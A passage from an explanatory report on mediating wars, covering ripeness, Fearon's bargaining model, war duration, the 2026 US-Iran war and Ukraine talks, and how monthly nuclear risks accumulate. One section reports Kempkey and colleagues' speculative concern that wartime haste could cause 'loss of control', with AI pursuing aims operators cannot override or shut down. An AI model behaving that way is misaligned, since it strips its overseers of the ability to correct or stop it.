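| All | 70 | 26 (37%) | 130 | 71 (55%) |

Mediation helps in each row but looks harmful in the total, because mediators mostly took the hard cases. Mediation can also look more effective than it is if opponents accept a mediator only once they already want to stop, as India and Pakistan may have done on 10 May, since they would have reached an agreement anyway. Researchers can adjust for things they can measure, such as the level of violence, but hardly for a leader's private willingness to settle.

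When nuclear weapons are close to being used in a crisis, the short-term benefit of mediation probably outweighs the long-term harm. After helping to stop such a crisis, a government should use the quieter years to work on the underlying dispute before its leverage fades.

### AI tools for mediators

A mediator could use forecasting software to judge which of several crises needs attention first, or when the next attack is likely. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on questions about future events, and expert forecasters beat the best model of the time. Models have improved a lot since, but Li and colleagues still found them less reliable on political signals, which matter most to a mediator.

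The evidence on drafting is more encouraging, though it comes from outside diplomacy. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had a language model write statements meant to be acceptable to groups of British people with opposing views on public policy. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The participants gave the model their honest opinions and had nothing to lose from a compromise, whereas governments in a crisis hide what they would accept and may fear that a shared system will leak it.

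Translation software can shorten *r*. In October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full, partly because embassy staff had to translate and encode it. Software could now produce a draft translation in seconds. A bilingual official should still check the few words that matter most, such as "suspend" and "end", because an error there could lose more time than the software saved.

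None of these studies measured whether a ceasefire came sooner or lasted longer. The safest use at present is probably checking texts that people have written. A model can compare the two sides' drafts and find differences, such as when one says the firing stops at 3.30 a.m. and the other says 7 a.m., or when only one mentions talks at a neutral site. The mediator can raise these differences with both governments before anyone announces a ceasefire.

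## Mediating a war that lasts months or years

A mediator in a long war can usually try again after a round of talks fails, but finding a moment when both governments would rather settle than fight on is much harder. A government that has just lost a city may want talks while its opponent expects to take the next one. Six months later, their positions may be reversed.

### When both sides want to stop

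The American political scientist I. William Zartman calls a conflict *ripe* for negotiation when two conditions hold. First, both sides must feel caught in a *mutually hurting stalemate*, in which neither expects to win by escalating and both suffer from the deadlock, though not necessarily equally. A recent or approaching catastrophe can strengthen this feeling. Second, both must see a *way out*, which means only that they think a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one.

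Both conditions concern what leaders believe. A war may not be ripe for negotiation even when an army is losing 1,000 soldiers a week, if its government thinks the enemy will collapse by spring. Zartman treats ripeness as necessary but not sufficient, because someone still has to act on the opportunity.

Critics object that people recognise ripeness only afterwards, by whether the talks succeeded, so the idea predicts nothing. In response, Zartman proposes looking for evidence of the two beliefs before the talks begin, such as leaders admitting that they cannot sustain their losses or dropping their preconditions. That makes the idea testable in principle, but leaders hide such beliefs because admitting that the war is hurting them weakens their position. Losses can also make a government more determined to fight on in order to justify them. A mediator who waits for clear proof of ripeness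 may therefore miss several real chances to negotiate.

### Why a bargain can fail even when war is worse

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the puzzle of why states go to war. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so some bargain should always leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100. Both know that state A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and that each would lose 15 in the fighting, whoever won. Fighting is worth 45 to A (60 − 15) and 25 to B (40 − 15). Any division that gives A between 45 and 75 is better for both than fighting.

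One reason they may still fight is *private information*. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not. If A puts its chance of winning at 90 per cent, it will accept no less than 75. If B thinks A's chance is only 40 per cent, B will give up no more than 55. Talking alone cannot close this gap, because each side gains from exaggerating its strength. But a government cannot easily fake a won battle, so fighting can bring the two estimates close enough for there to be bargains both sides would accept.

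The other main reason is a *commitment problem*, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain later. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 95 per cent next year, when its new drone factories open. A will then accept no less than 80, which leaves B at most 20. B expects A to reopen the bargain at that point, and it can get 25 by fighting now, so it may refuse a generous offer today. More fighting does not solve this problem, because the two sides already agree about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later.

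A mediator needs to know whether a settlement is blocked because the two sides disagree about how the war is likely to go or because they don't trust each other to keep a deal. Sharing trustworthy information about the battlefield helps with the first problem. The second requires something that penalises a later breach or makes it difficult, such as foreign guarantees, a demilitarised strip, or concessions that both sides make in small matching steps. Most long wars probably involve both problems.

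### How long wars last

Any figure for the length of wars depends on what counts as a war. The Correlates of War project, the most widely used dataset on the subject, counts a conflict as an interstate war when the armed forces of states fight each other and at least 1,000 combatants die within 12 months. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program records an armed conflict once it causes 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year and classifies it as a war at 1,000.

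In the CSIS commentary *How Does It End?* (2022), Benjamin Jensen used Uppsala data from 1946 onwards and found that 26 per cent of interstate wars ended within a month and another 25 per cent within a year. Wars that continued past a year lasted more than a decade on average, often as sporadic clashes.

| Stage of the war | Share still being fought at the start | Average chance of ending per month |
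|---|---|---|
| First month | 100% | 26% |
| Months 2 to 12 | 74% | about 4% |
| After the first year | 49% | less than 1% |

The last row probably makes long wars look more hopeless than they are. With a low threshold for deaths, a border dispute that kills a few dozen soldiers a year can count as continuing long after the main fighting has stopped.

The table also does not prove that a war becomes harder to end as it goes on. Suppose half of all wars have a 30 per cent chance of ending each month and the other half have a 1 per cent chance. The average chance falls from 15.5 per cent in the first month to about 1.4 per cent in the thirteenth because nearly all the wars in the first group have ended, even though no individual war's chance has changed. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam reached a similar conclusion in 1996 from interstate wars between 1816 and 1985. Once they accounted for factors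 such as military strategy, terrain and the balance of forces, how long a war had lasted did little to predict its chance of ending.

A mediator has reason to expect an old war to be hard to settle, but not to give up on it. If the monthly chance of a settlement is 1 per cent, it takes nearly six years to reach an even chance of one. Raising the monthly chance to 3 per cent cuts that to just under two years.

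### Openings in the 2026 Iran war

The war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about one-fifth of global oil supplies. On 6 March Trump ruled out any deal except unconditional surrender. On 25 March Pakistan delivered a 15-point American proposal that would have ended Iran's nuclear programme and limited its missiles. Iran rejected it and demanded reparations and recognition of its sovereignty over the strait.

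**The ceasefire of 8 April.** Trump threatened to destroy Iranian power plants and bridges unless Iran reopened the strait by 7 April. Pakistan proposed a 45-day truce followed by talks on a permanent settlement. Iran refused a temporary truce and replied with a ten-point proposal. As the deadline approached, Pakistan asked for a truce of only two weeks, and both sides agreed. Trump called Iran's proposal a workable basis for talks, and Iran told its public that he had accepted it. The threatened attack fits Zartman's idea of an approaching catastrophe, and neither side had to give up much for a short pause.

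The sides soon disagreed about what they had accepted. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced that the ceasefire covered Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Iran's ally Hezbollah. Israel and the United States said it did not. Within hours Israel launched its heaviest strikes of the war on Lebanon, and Iranian media said Iran had stopped traffic through the strait in response. Iran had also published several versions of its ten points, and the Persian and English texts differed.

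On 11 and 12 April, Pakistan brought Vance together in Islamabad with Iran's parliamentary speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, and its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi. They negotiated for 21 hours, first through the mediators and then face to face. Vance left what he called a "final and best offer". An Iranian spokesman said that two or three important questions had blocked agreement, according to Global Times' *US-Iran negotiations end without deal; mistrust, gap in terms among major obstacles* (2026). The main ones were the strait and the nuclear programme. Liu Zhongmin of Shanghai International Studies University told the newspaper that the two sides had rushed into talks and disagreed over the preconditions from the start.

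On 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. Each side could now put slow economic pressure on the other. Iran could keep oil prices high by closing the strait, and the United States could drain Iran's income by stopping its ships. Both therefore had a reason to wait for the other to give in.

Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April but kept the blockade, and Iran sent nobody to a planned second round of talks. Pakistan, the mediator, was also losing trust. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that Pakistan always took Trump's interests into account, and American officials suspected that Pakistan was making Iran's position sound more positive than it was. A mediator may start a negotiation by presenting each side as more willing than it is, as perhaps happened between India and Pakistan in 2025, but over two months the parties have time to compare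 what they were told with what the other side does.

The memorandum of 17 June, a 14-point agreement brokered by Pakistan and Qatar, gave the United States and Iran 60 days to negotiate a final deal. The full text appears in Khaleej Times' *What are the 14 points in US-Iran peace deal?* (2026). The United States would start lifting the blockade at once and finish within 30 days. It would also allow Iranian oil sales and make frozen funds available. Iran would use its "best efforts" to give commercial ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days, and clear the mines within 30 days. The text expressly included Lebanon, which removed one ambiguity from April.

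The US agreement with Iran left several terms unclear or unsettled. "Best efforts" does not specify how many safe passages are enough, or whether Iran may tell ships which route to take. The two sides agreed to establish a mechanism to monitor compliance but did not describe it, and they left the future of Iran's enriched uranium to the final deal. *US releases official agreement with Iran*, by Treene, Liptak and Salem, reports that a senior American official likened the deal to a dial, with more economic relief in return for better Iranian behaviour. Such an arrangement needs someone both sides trust to judge that behaviour, but nobody had that job.

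The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, three weeks after the signing. After attacks on three tankers in the strait, the United States struck more than 80 military targets and withdrew permission for new Iranian oil sales. Iran fired missiles at American bases in Bahrain and Kuwait. Business Standard's *US-Iran conflict* reports that the United States considered the tanker attacks a direct violation of the memorandum, while Iran said the American strikes violated the memorandum's first paragraph. Earlier flare-ups had been limited exchanges of attack and reply. This time, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026), American forces struck for a second consecutive night and hit 90 targets over a wider area, which Iran said included two bridges. Iran then attacked Jordan.

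The Irish Times' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) blames vague wording and the decision to leave the critical issues to a second phase. A commitment problem may also have contributed. In Iran International's *Hardline lawmaker says negotiations have always benefited Iran’s enemies*, the historian Arash Azizi suggested that Iranian hardliners may have feared 60 days of normal traffic because reasserting control over the strait afterwards would be harder. Washington, by contrast, could restore its sanctions almost immediately. If that is right, clearer wording alone would not have saved the agreement, because by keeping to it Iran would have lost bargaining power before the main negotiations had produced anything.

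Other analysts in the same discussion read the attacks differently. Jonatan Sayeh of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies thought Tehran was testing how much it could do without losing the economic benefits. Azizi did not think the memorandum had failed yet, since neither government seemed eager for full-scale war. Trump declared the ceasefire over but said negotiations would continue.

By late August the two sides had paused their attacks, and Qatar's prime minister went to Tehran to try to reopen the strait, according to Geo News' *Qatar seeks Iran talks as US doubles down on sanctions* (2026). Iran wanted to build on the June terms. Hilotin's *Trump shuts the door on Iran deal* reports that Trump would not return to them and preferred economic pressure. Talks at the UN General Assembly in September did not break the deadlock.

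Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026), a Reuters account, describes the two sides' positions in mid-November. Trump expected the blockade to force concessions. Iran's leaders, encouraged by Republican losses in the American midterm elections, demanded that Washington move first by ending the blockade, releasing frozen assets and restoring oil sales before substantive talks. In return, they would reopen the strait and promise to discuss the nuclear programme later. Washington wanted simultaneous steps, with nuclear commitments it could verify from the outset.

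Both countries were suffering, but each thought the other would give in first, so Zartman's first condition was only partly met. The second was met even less. A European official said that a core of Revolutionary Guards officers believed they had won and saw no reason to negotiate. Alan Eyre, a former American diplomat, said, "Everyone is scared of being the softest hardliner." Ghalibaf's part in an earlier interim agreement had hurt him politically.

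To get round this, European officials suggested that each side make its concessions to third parties, mainly the Gulf states. Iran could then say it had met its neighbours' wishes rather than America's. The Gulf states have a strong interest in such a deal, since more than 7,000 Iranian missiles and drones hit them during the war, but they have little leverage over either side.

Qatar was still reporting "ongoing communications among all parties" on 1 December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Two days later, Qatari and Emirati officials met Vance at the White House. On 5 December, Araghchi told the Doha Forum, an annual conference in Qatar, that Iran's proposal based on the June memorandum still stood and that the next step was up to Washington. Qatar's prime minister admitted that mediation sometimes reached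 a stalemate, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) reports. The United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes, though less often.

### A fast opening and a long war

With the help of AI, American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. This very high combat tempo did not make the war short, and on 5 December it was 280 days old.

The intense air campaign ended quickly, after 39 days, and the fighting in July could be counted as a new war. That choice matters for statistics but less for a mediator, because the air campaign left open who controls the strait and what happens to the uranium, and those questions brought the fighting back.

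Software that finds radar stations quickly is of limited help with such questions. Iran could keep ships out of the strait with mines, small boats and occasional missiles, because even a modest risk of losing a tanker was enough to keep shipping companies away. Destroying most of these weapons would not necessarily reopen the strait, because the attacker would have to convince insurers and crews that few enough were left.

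A rapid campaign against leaders may also remove the people who could agree to stop. The war killed Khamenei and Ali Larijani, a key figure in the earlier negotiations. In December Araghchi said he had still not met the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. A mediator can have a good channel to a foreign minister who cannot say whether the armed forces will accept his terms.

This case counts against the claim that the side that strikes fastest can expect a quick settlement. It does not show that AI made the war longer, because nobody can observe the same war without the software, and a slower campaign might have met the same resistance.

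### The Ukraine talks

By early 2026, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had lasted almost four years. American, Russian and Ukrainian officials met in Abu Dhabi on 23 and 24 January and again on 4 and 5 February. The second round produced an exchange of 157 prisoners from each side, and the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue. A further round in Geneva on 17 and 18 February made some progress on how to monitor a ceasefire but none on territory. The war in the Gulf then disrupted plans to meet again in Abu Dhabi in early March.

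Russia demanded that Ukraine give up the part of the Donetsk region it still held. Russia expected to take the land by force eventually if Ukraine refused, and hoped that Western support for Ukraine would fade. Ukraine expected Russia's losses and economic strain to grow, and the European Union had agreed in December to lend Ukraine 90 billion euros. Each side could therefore see another year of fighting as a way to get better terms.

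Those differences are about information, and fighting might in time settle them. The territory also raises a commitment problem. The part of Donetsk that Russia wanted contains some of Ukraine's strongest fortifications. If Ukraine handed them over, Russia could attack again from a better position, so Ukraine asked for firm security guarantees first. Russia objected to the Western troops who might have made those guarantees credible. More fighting would not solve the commitment problem, even if both sides came to agree exactly on how the front would move.

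The talks show that mediators can achieve something useful without a ripe moment. Exchanging prisoners changes neither side's prospects in the war, so governments that expect to gain by waiting can still agree to it. An exchange also gives officials practice in carrying out agreements with each other.

### Whether AI and drones prolong wars

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay treat AI as a technology that makes prediction easy, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a satellite image is a missile launcher. As prediction becomes easier, good data and *judgement* become more valuable because people use them together with prediction. By judgement, Goldfarb and Lindsay mean deciding what matters and how much. Software may give a 94 per cent probability that a building is a headquarters, but somebody still has to decide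 whether destroying it is worth the civilian deaths or the risk of a wider war.

Automation works best when data are plentiful and people agree on the goal, as in much of logistics. War often lacks both. The enemy hides, sends false signals and changes its methods, so older data become unreliable. Commanders and politicians disagree about aims, which also shift. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to attack each other's data and exploit each other's confusion about goals. They therefore predict uncertainty, friction and controversy rather than rapid, decisive robotic wars, and conclude that people will matter more.

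They wrote before armed forces used language models to rank targets and draft plans of attack, which goes beyond filling in missing information. Such systems can also suggest how to weigh one aim against another, but a suggestion does not settle a political disagreement. In the Iran war, no forecast could determine how much nuclear risk Washington should accept in exchange for an open strait. Their argument that AI cannot settle such questions has held up better than their description of AI as prediction alone.

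Ukraine provides the best evidence that new weapons can slow a war. Cheap drones monitor the ground for many kilometres on either side of the front and attack vehicles and soldiers that gather for an assault. Armies therefore advance in small groups, which can slip through but struggle to hold ground. CSIS estimated in January 2026 that Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had advanced an average of 15 to 70 metres a day. At those rates, an army would need about two to nine years to advance 50 kilometres.

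Drones are only one cause of this. Mines, artillery, fortifications and shortages of trained infantry also slow attacks, and the front had already hardened in late 2022, before small attack drones became so numerous. Humans pilot most of the drones, so the slow front is better evidence of the effects of cheap sensors and explosives than of the effects of AI. Software that guides a drone through jamming could strengthen the defence further, but it could equally help an attacker clear a path.

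AI may also prolong wars by weakening the pressures that end them. If machines replace soldiers at the front, fewer soldiers die in a stalemate, and a government can tolerate it for longer. Fighting may also reveal less about who is stronger. When a software update can change how well thousands of drones perform, last month's battles are a poor guide to next month's, and each side can hope that its next update will turn the war in its favor. Both effects follow from the theory, but researchers have not yet measured either.

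Some writers, including Annett and some strategists who write about hyperwar, expect rapid victories. They argue that a force that sees and decides faster can break an enemy's ability to respond before the enemy adapts. The 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh gives this argument some support. Azerbaijani drones destroyed much of the Armenian side's air defence and armour, and the war ended after 44 days. The drones relied mostly on remote pilots, but AI could give a larger force the same advantage at greater speed.

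Azerbaijan also had infantry, which in early November captured Shusha, a hilltop town that overlooks the region's capital. Within days, Armenia accepted a ceasefire brokered by Russia. The Armenian side had no comparable drones and no good way to keep hurting Azerbaijan after losing the town. In Ukraine, by contrast, both sides have drones and industries to replace them, and in the Gulf, Iran could still threaten shipping after weeks of bombing.

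The three wars suggest that AI is most likely to shorten a war when one side has a large lead, wants something its troops can seize, and faces an enemy with no other way to hurt it. When those conditions are missing, faster strikes may bring an early truce, as in April, without resolving the dispute. Three wars that differ in many other ways are not enough to establish a rule, but a government that expects its software to bring a quick victory should ask which of these conditions it meets.

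### Telling an opening from a pause to rearm

Almost every army uses a ceasefire to restock, so rearmament is a poor sign of bad faith. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the Doha Forum that Iran was rearming, according to Infokava (2026). A government that wanted peace but feared another attack would do the same. Suppose a mediator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a government in a ceasefire wants peace. If nine in ten governments that want peace restock, and every government that plans to attack does too, learning that this one is restocking lowers the chance only to 47 per cent.

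The mediator learns more from actions that a government planning to attack would avoid. Suppose, for illustration, that six in ten sincere governments would clear their mines early, but only one in ten insincere ones would. Mine clearance then raises the chance that a government is sincere from 50 to 86 per cent. Withdrawing artillery beyond its range or sending reservists home works in the same way. A mediator can ask how much any gesture would hinder a government that meant to resume the war next month. A promise to hold talks would hardly hinder it at all.

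An offer is also more convincing when the commanders who would have to stop firing endorse it, or when leaders begin to explain at home why a compromise is acceptable. In April Iran told its public that it had forced America to accept its plan, which made later concessions harder to defend. Leaders who claim victory in public may still be sincere when they show flexibility in private, but their claims leave negotiators exposed, as happened to Ghalibaf.

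The text of an agreement gives further evidence of whether governments intend to keep it. Those that do have a reason to settle who will monitor it, what counts as a breach and what happens after one. Those that resist such details may want to stay free to resume fighting, or they may be unable to agree. The mediator can find out which by proposing a small, specific measure, such as a joint office that must report on any attack on a ship within 24 hours. In June the two sides could have set up such an office before the first tanker sailed.

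The first violation is usually the best test of whether a government wants the agreement to last. A government that does will ask for an explanation, accept an inquiry or limit its reply to the unit responsible, while one that was waiting for a pretext will widen its targets. Even then, a mediator should be slow to conclude that the opening was false, since leaders who want peace may retaliate to protect themselves from rivals at home. After the first tanker attack, for example, the mediator could ask Iran to name the unit that fired and the United States to hold its strikes for 48 hours. The mediator would learn more from a refusal by either government than from another statement in favour of peace.

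## Whether a long war still carries catastrophic risk

A mediator in a long war can wait for another opening, but the war could become far worse in the meantime. The risk of waiting depends on how dangerous each month is and whether that danger falls as the war goes on.

### How small monthly risks add up

Let *h* be the hazard of a catastrophe, such as nuclear use, in one month of war. The chance of getting through that month safely is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *n* such months is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The total risk is therefore

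1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If the hazard of nuclear use is 0.5 per cent a month, a five-year war carries a total risk of about 26 per cent. If the monthly hazard starts at 0.5 per cent but halves each year, the total is about 11 per cent. The table compares these wars with a war in which the hazard rises temporarily and with a single short crisis. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured this hazard in any war.

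| | Total after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level hazard of 0.5% a month | 6% | 26% | 45% |
| Hazard that starts at 0.5% and halves each year | 6% | 11% | 11% |
| Hazard of 0.1% a month, but 5% in three months of the third year | 1% | 19% | 24% |
| One two-week crisis | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Per day, the crisis is more than 20 times as dangerous as the war with a level hazard. But a five-year war lasts about 130 times as long, so its total risk is higher. In the second row, the total risk almost stops growing and would stay just above 11 per cent however long the war went on. In the third row, three bad months produce most of the risk, and an average over the whole war would hide them.

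Leaders deciding today can ignore the risk from months that have already passed safely. After two years without a catastrophe, the risk over the next three years is about 17 per cent if the hazard is constant, but about 3 per cent if it has been halving. A government weighing a poor settlement against three more years of war would want to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

### A leader facing defeat

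Leaders who expect to lose a war, and perhaps their power or lives with it, may take risks they wouldn't take if they were winning. Days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the American political scientist Barry Posen warned that escalation could lead to nuclear use if the campaign began to look like a military catastrophe for Russia. A November 2026 commentary on the Ukrainian news site ZAXID.NET quotes his warning but disputes it.

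The warning seemed most urgent in autumn 2022, when Ukrainian forces were advancing. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, US intelligence agencies at one point put the likelihood of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. The Biden administration set up task forces and ran simulations to plan a response. In November Russia withdrew its troops across the Dnipro River in fairly good order, and its lines did not collapse. Because the estimate applied only if they did, the absence of nuclear use does not show that it was wrong. The overall risk from this route was also lower than 50 per cent. If the chance of a collapse was one in five, for example, the risk was 10 per cent.

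Concern rose again in August 2026, when people close to the Kremlin told Bloomberg that peace talks had reached a dead end. Meduza's *Kremlin sources tell Bloomberg that Putin is preparing to escalate the war* (2026) reports that a growing number of Russian officials believed Putin could eventually use tactical nuclear weapons. These officials were guessing, and Bloomberg reported no signs of preparations to use them. Russia was weighing heavier strikes on Kyiv with conventional missiles.

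Alexander Gabuev, who directs the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center in Berlin, called the risk of nuclear use extremely low. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports his reasons: a nuclear strike would achieve little on a modern battlefield, breaking the nuclear taboo would harm Russia politically, and Moscow has little motive to use nuclear weapons while it can still escalate by conventional means. The last reason may weaken as a war goes on, because a government that answers every setback with heavier strikes may run out of ways to escalate conventionally.

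Other governments have tried to deter Putin from using nuclear weapons. China and India warned him against it, according to NDTV's *Putin Could Deploy Tactical Nukes In Ukraine As 'Last Resort'*. Fiona Hill, a former White House adviser, told Bloomberg that the Biden administration had threatened to respond to a nuclear attack with a conventional American strike on Russia.

Indian Defense News' *Russian Leader Medvedev Warns of Possible Nuclear Strike* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Russia had not used nuclear weapons in the war in Ukraine because there had been no "direct necessity". He added that Russia's opponents had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, interprets such statements as a campaign to frighten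 Western countries out of supporting Ukraine. According to the Ukrainian site Obozrevatel, the Institute thinks that years of Ukrainian strikes inside Russia have not made nuclear use more likely. Russia had not used nuclear weapons in the 57 months of war up to 5 December 2026.

### Great powers drawn in

A great power can enter a smaller war through an alliance, after an accident, or because it gradually changes its mind about who is attacking it. According to Meduza, Moscow increasingly sees Ukrainian strikes as attacks by NATO members, because those countries supply the weapons and intelligence.

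The war also spills over borders. In November 2026 three Russian missiles hit Polish territory, according to Polish prosecutors. A Ukrainian drone struck a Russian cargo ship, the Sparta II, in the Gulf of Finland, and the ship drifted into Finnish waters. The Greek news site Newsbomb reports both incidents. Poland and Finland belong to NATO, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but neither incident led to a wider war. NDTV reports an American intelligence assessment that Putin could consider testing the alliance in the coming years with a limited operation, such as a cyberattack or a small ground incursion. The Kremlin dismissed reports of a possible attack on NATO as scare stories.

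Azernews' *Russia's nuclear dilemma becomes more dangerous as its internal fault lines deepen* describes deliberate nuclear use as unlikely, but says that the possibility of an accident or miscalculation grows as the war continues. This is true even if the risk each month stays constant, because a longer war has more months in which something can go wrong. The monthly risk rises only if conditions change, such as when more armed forces operate close together or fewer working channels remain between governments.

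The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. But on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg.

### Strikes on warning and nuclear sites

A long war gives both sides more time to hit something the other's nuclear forces depend on. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a ballistic-missile warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons, at several Russian air bases. Ukraine had conventional reasons for such attacks, since these bombers also launch missiles at its cities. But in a crisis, staff at a warning centre may take the loss of a radar as a sign of attack, as NORAD would have.

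Russia has tolerated more than its published policy suggests. In November 2024 it widened the conditions for nuclear use to include a mass launch of cruise missiles and drones across its border. Ukraine has since launched many large drone raids into Russia, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. This is fairly good evidence that a drone raid alone will not lead to nuclear use, but weaker evidence about a raid that happens to disable a radar while officers are already trying to explain a false alarm.

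Strikes damaged the Natanz nuclear site in early March 2026, during the Iran war. When Li and colleagues asked language models about that moment, the models rated nuclear threats much more likely than nuclear use. One answer was that Iran might announce its withdrawal from its remaining nuclear commitments. Bombing an enrichment plant does not cause a nuclear explosion, though it can release toxic and radioactive material. A strike on a working reactor could contaminate a much larger area, but it would probably not cause mass death on the scale of a great-power war.

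### A reason to build the bomb

A state that has been bombed may conclude that nuclear weapons would have protected it. According to Khaleej Times, a senior European official told Reuters in November 2026 that Iran had "every incentive" to pursue a secret nuclear programme to deter future American attacks. That official and another Western official said intelligence reports indicated that much of Iran's highly enriched uranium was probably deep inside Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz. A second European official said the American campaign had made the nuclear problem worse.

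None of this shows that Iran has decided to build a bomb. Iran says its programme is purely civilian, and it would risk another attack if anyone discovered secret weapons work. But it refuses to readmit inspectors while the war continues, so a longer war means other governments must rely on intelligence reports for longer. They might fail to detect a weapons programme, or bomb Iran again because they wrongly believe it has one.

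This route can lead to catastrophe long after the fighting stops, so a formula that counts only the months of war leaves it out. Suppose a war ends safely but creates a new nuclear rivalry with a hazard of 0.05 per cent a month, a tenth of the wartime hazard in the first row of the table. Over 30 years, the total risk from the rivalry would be about 16 per cent. However, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 2012 that an Iranian bomb would make the Middle East more stable, because Iran and Israel would deter each other.

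### AI put into service too early

Armed forces that are losing soldiers and territory may accept AI that they would have rejected in peacetime. Kempkey and colleagues describe several ways this could end in *loss of control*, meaning that AI systems pursue aims their operators can no longer predict or override. An army under pressure at the front could cut its testing short. A state short of trained staff might hand AI more of its intelligence and command work, along with the access and authority that work requires. If a system then misbehaved in a war zone, outsiders might not notice, blame the enemy, or be unable to get in and shut it down.

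Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their study and do not assign probabilities to it. They also give reasons to doubt it. Commanders may become more cautious in wartime, because they could lose the battle if a weapon fails. Safety may not reduce performance. Commercial and military competition might produce the same haste without a war.

The war in Ukraine gives some support to the claim about haste. According to Kempkey and colleagues, it has cut the development cycle of military AI from years to months. They also cite a 2024 Ukrainian statement that the country's Avengers software flagged about 12,000 Russian targets a week, or one every 50 seconds. None of these systems has caused a catastrophe, and fast development does not prove that they are unreliable, since engineers at the front also learn quickly what fails.

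The worst case would be unreliable AI in nuclear forces. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. This would combine a losing leader's willingness to gamble with the risk that the AI could assess the situation incorrectly.

### From smaller wars to great-power war

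Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang set out to test the common assumption that smaller wars matter much less than great-power wars as a source of catastrophic risk. They break the path from one to the other into four factors:

smaller wars × involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

The first factor is how often smaller wars break out that great powers might plausibly join. The other three are the chance that great powers back opposing sides, the chance that this creates pressure for a direct clash, and the chance that diplomacy and restraint fail to relieve that pressure. Kempkey and colleagues write the product as a probability given that a smaller war has occurred. Since the product includes how often such wars occur, it makes more sense as the expected number of great-power wars in a period.

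They give no values for the formula, but invented numbers show how it behaves. Suppose ten such wars occur in a decade, great powers back opposing sides in 30 per cent of them, and 40 per cent of those produce pressure for a direct clash. That gives 1.2 dangerous confrontations a decade. If de-escalation succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.024 a decade. If it succeeds 96 per cent of the time, the number doubles to 0.048. When crisis management is very reliable, a small drop in reliability can raise the risk as much as doubling the number of wars.

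Historical data give only rough values for these factors. Kempkey and colleagues cite studies in which states honoured between 23 and 30 per cent of all their alliance obligations, but about 75 per cent of specific military commitments. They also cite a study of 58 cases in which great powers had promised to defend an ally. Deterrence failed in 41 per cent of those cases, but an attack on an ally does not always lead to a war between great powers.

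A second formula covers indirect effects. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war and by an "instability effect", which measures how much smaller wars worsen relations. A value of 1 means no effect, and 1.2 would raise the risk by a fifth. A smaller war may worsen relations by serving as a testing ground for AI weapons and so speeding up an arms race between countries that are not fighting in it. One great power may also replace another as a region's protector, as Russia has replaced France in parts of the Sahel.

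Kempkey and colleagues think that as AI advances, involvement and escalation are likely to increase, and the capacity for de-escalation is somewhat likely to deteriorate. They are judging only the direction of these changes, which they say may be small. They conclude that the evidence does not support treating smaller wars as a minor source of risk, but they do not estimate how the two risks compare.

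The best evidence against Kempkey and colleagues is the Cold War, which saw dozens of proxy wars (wars in which rival powers back opposing sides) but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They credit crisis management rather than low pressure, and they doubt that the conditions that helped, such as having hours to decide, will survive in wars fought with AI. They acknowledge that using proxies can be a form of restraint. Russia used them in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 to avoid a larger confrontation, and tensions with NATO rose sharply when Russia sent its own army.

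Proxy wars may have carried a real risk of escalation even though none became a war between the superpowers. If there were 40 proxy wars and each had a 2 per cent chance of escalating that far, there would still be about a 45 per cent chance that none did. Even if the chance were 7 per cent in each war, the probability of seeing none would be just above 5 per cent, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. The count also depends on how great powers are defined. American and Chinese armies fought each other for more than two years in Korea, and the Correlates of War project counts China as a major power from 1950, so by its definition the Korean War did become a war between great powers.

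### What the sizes of past wars show

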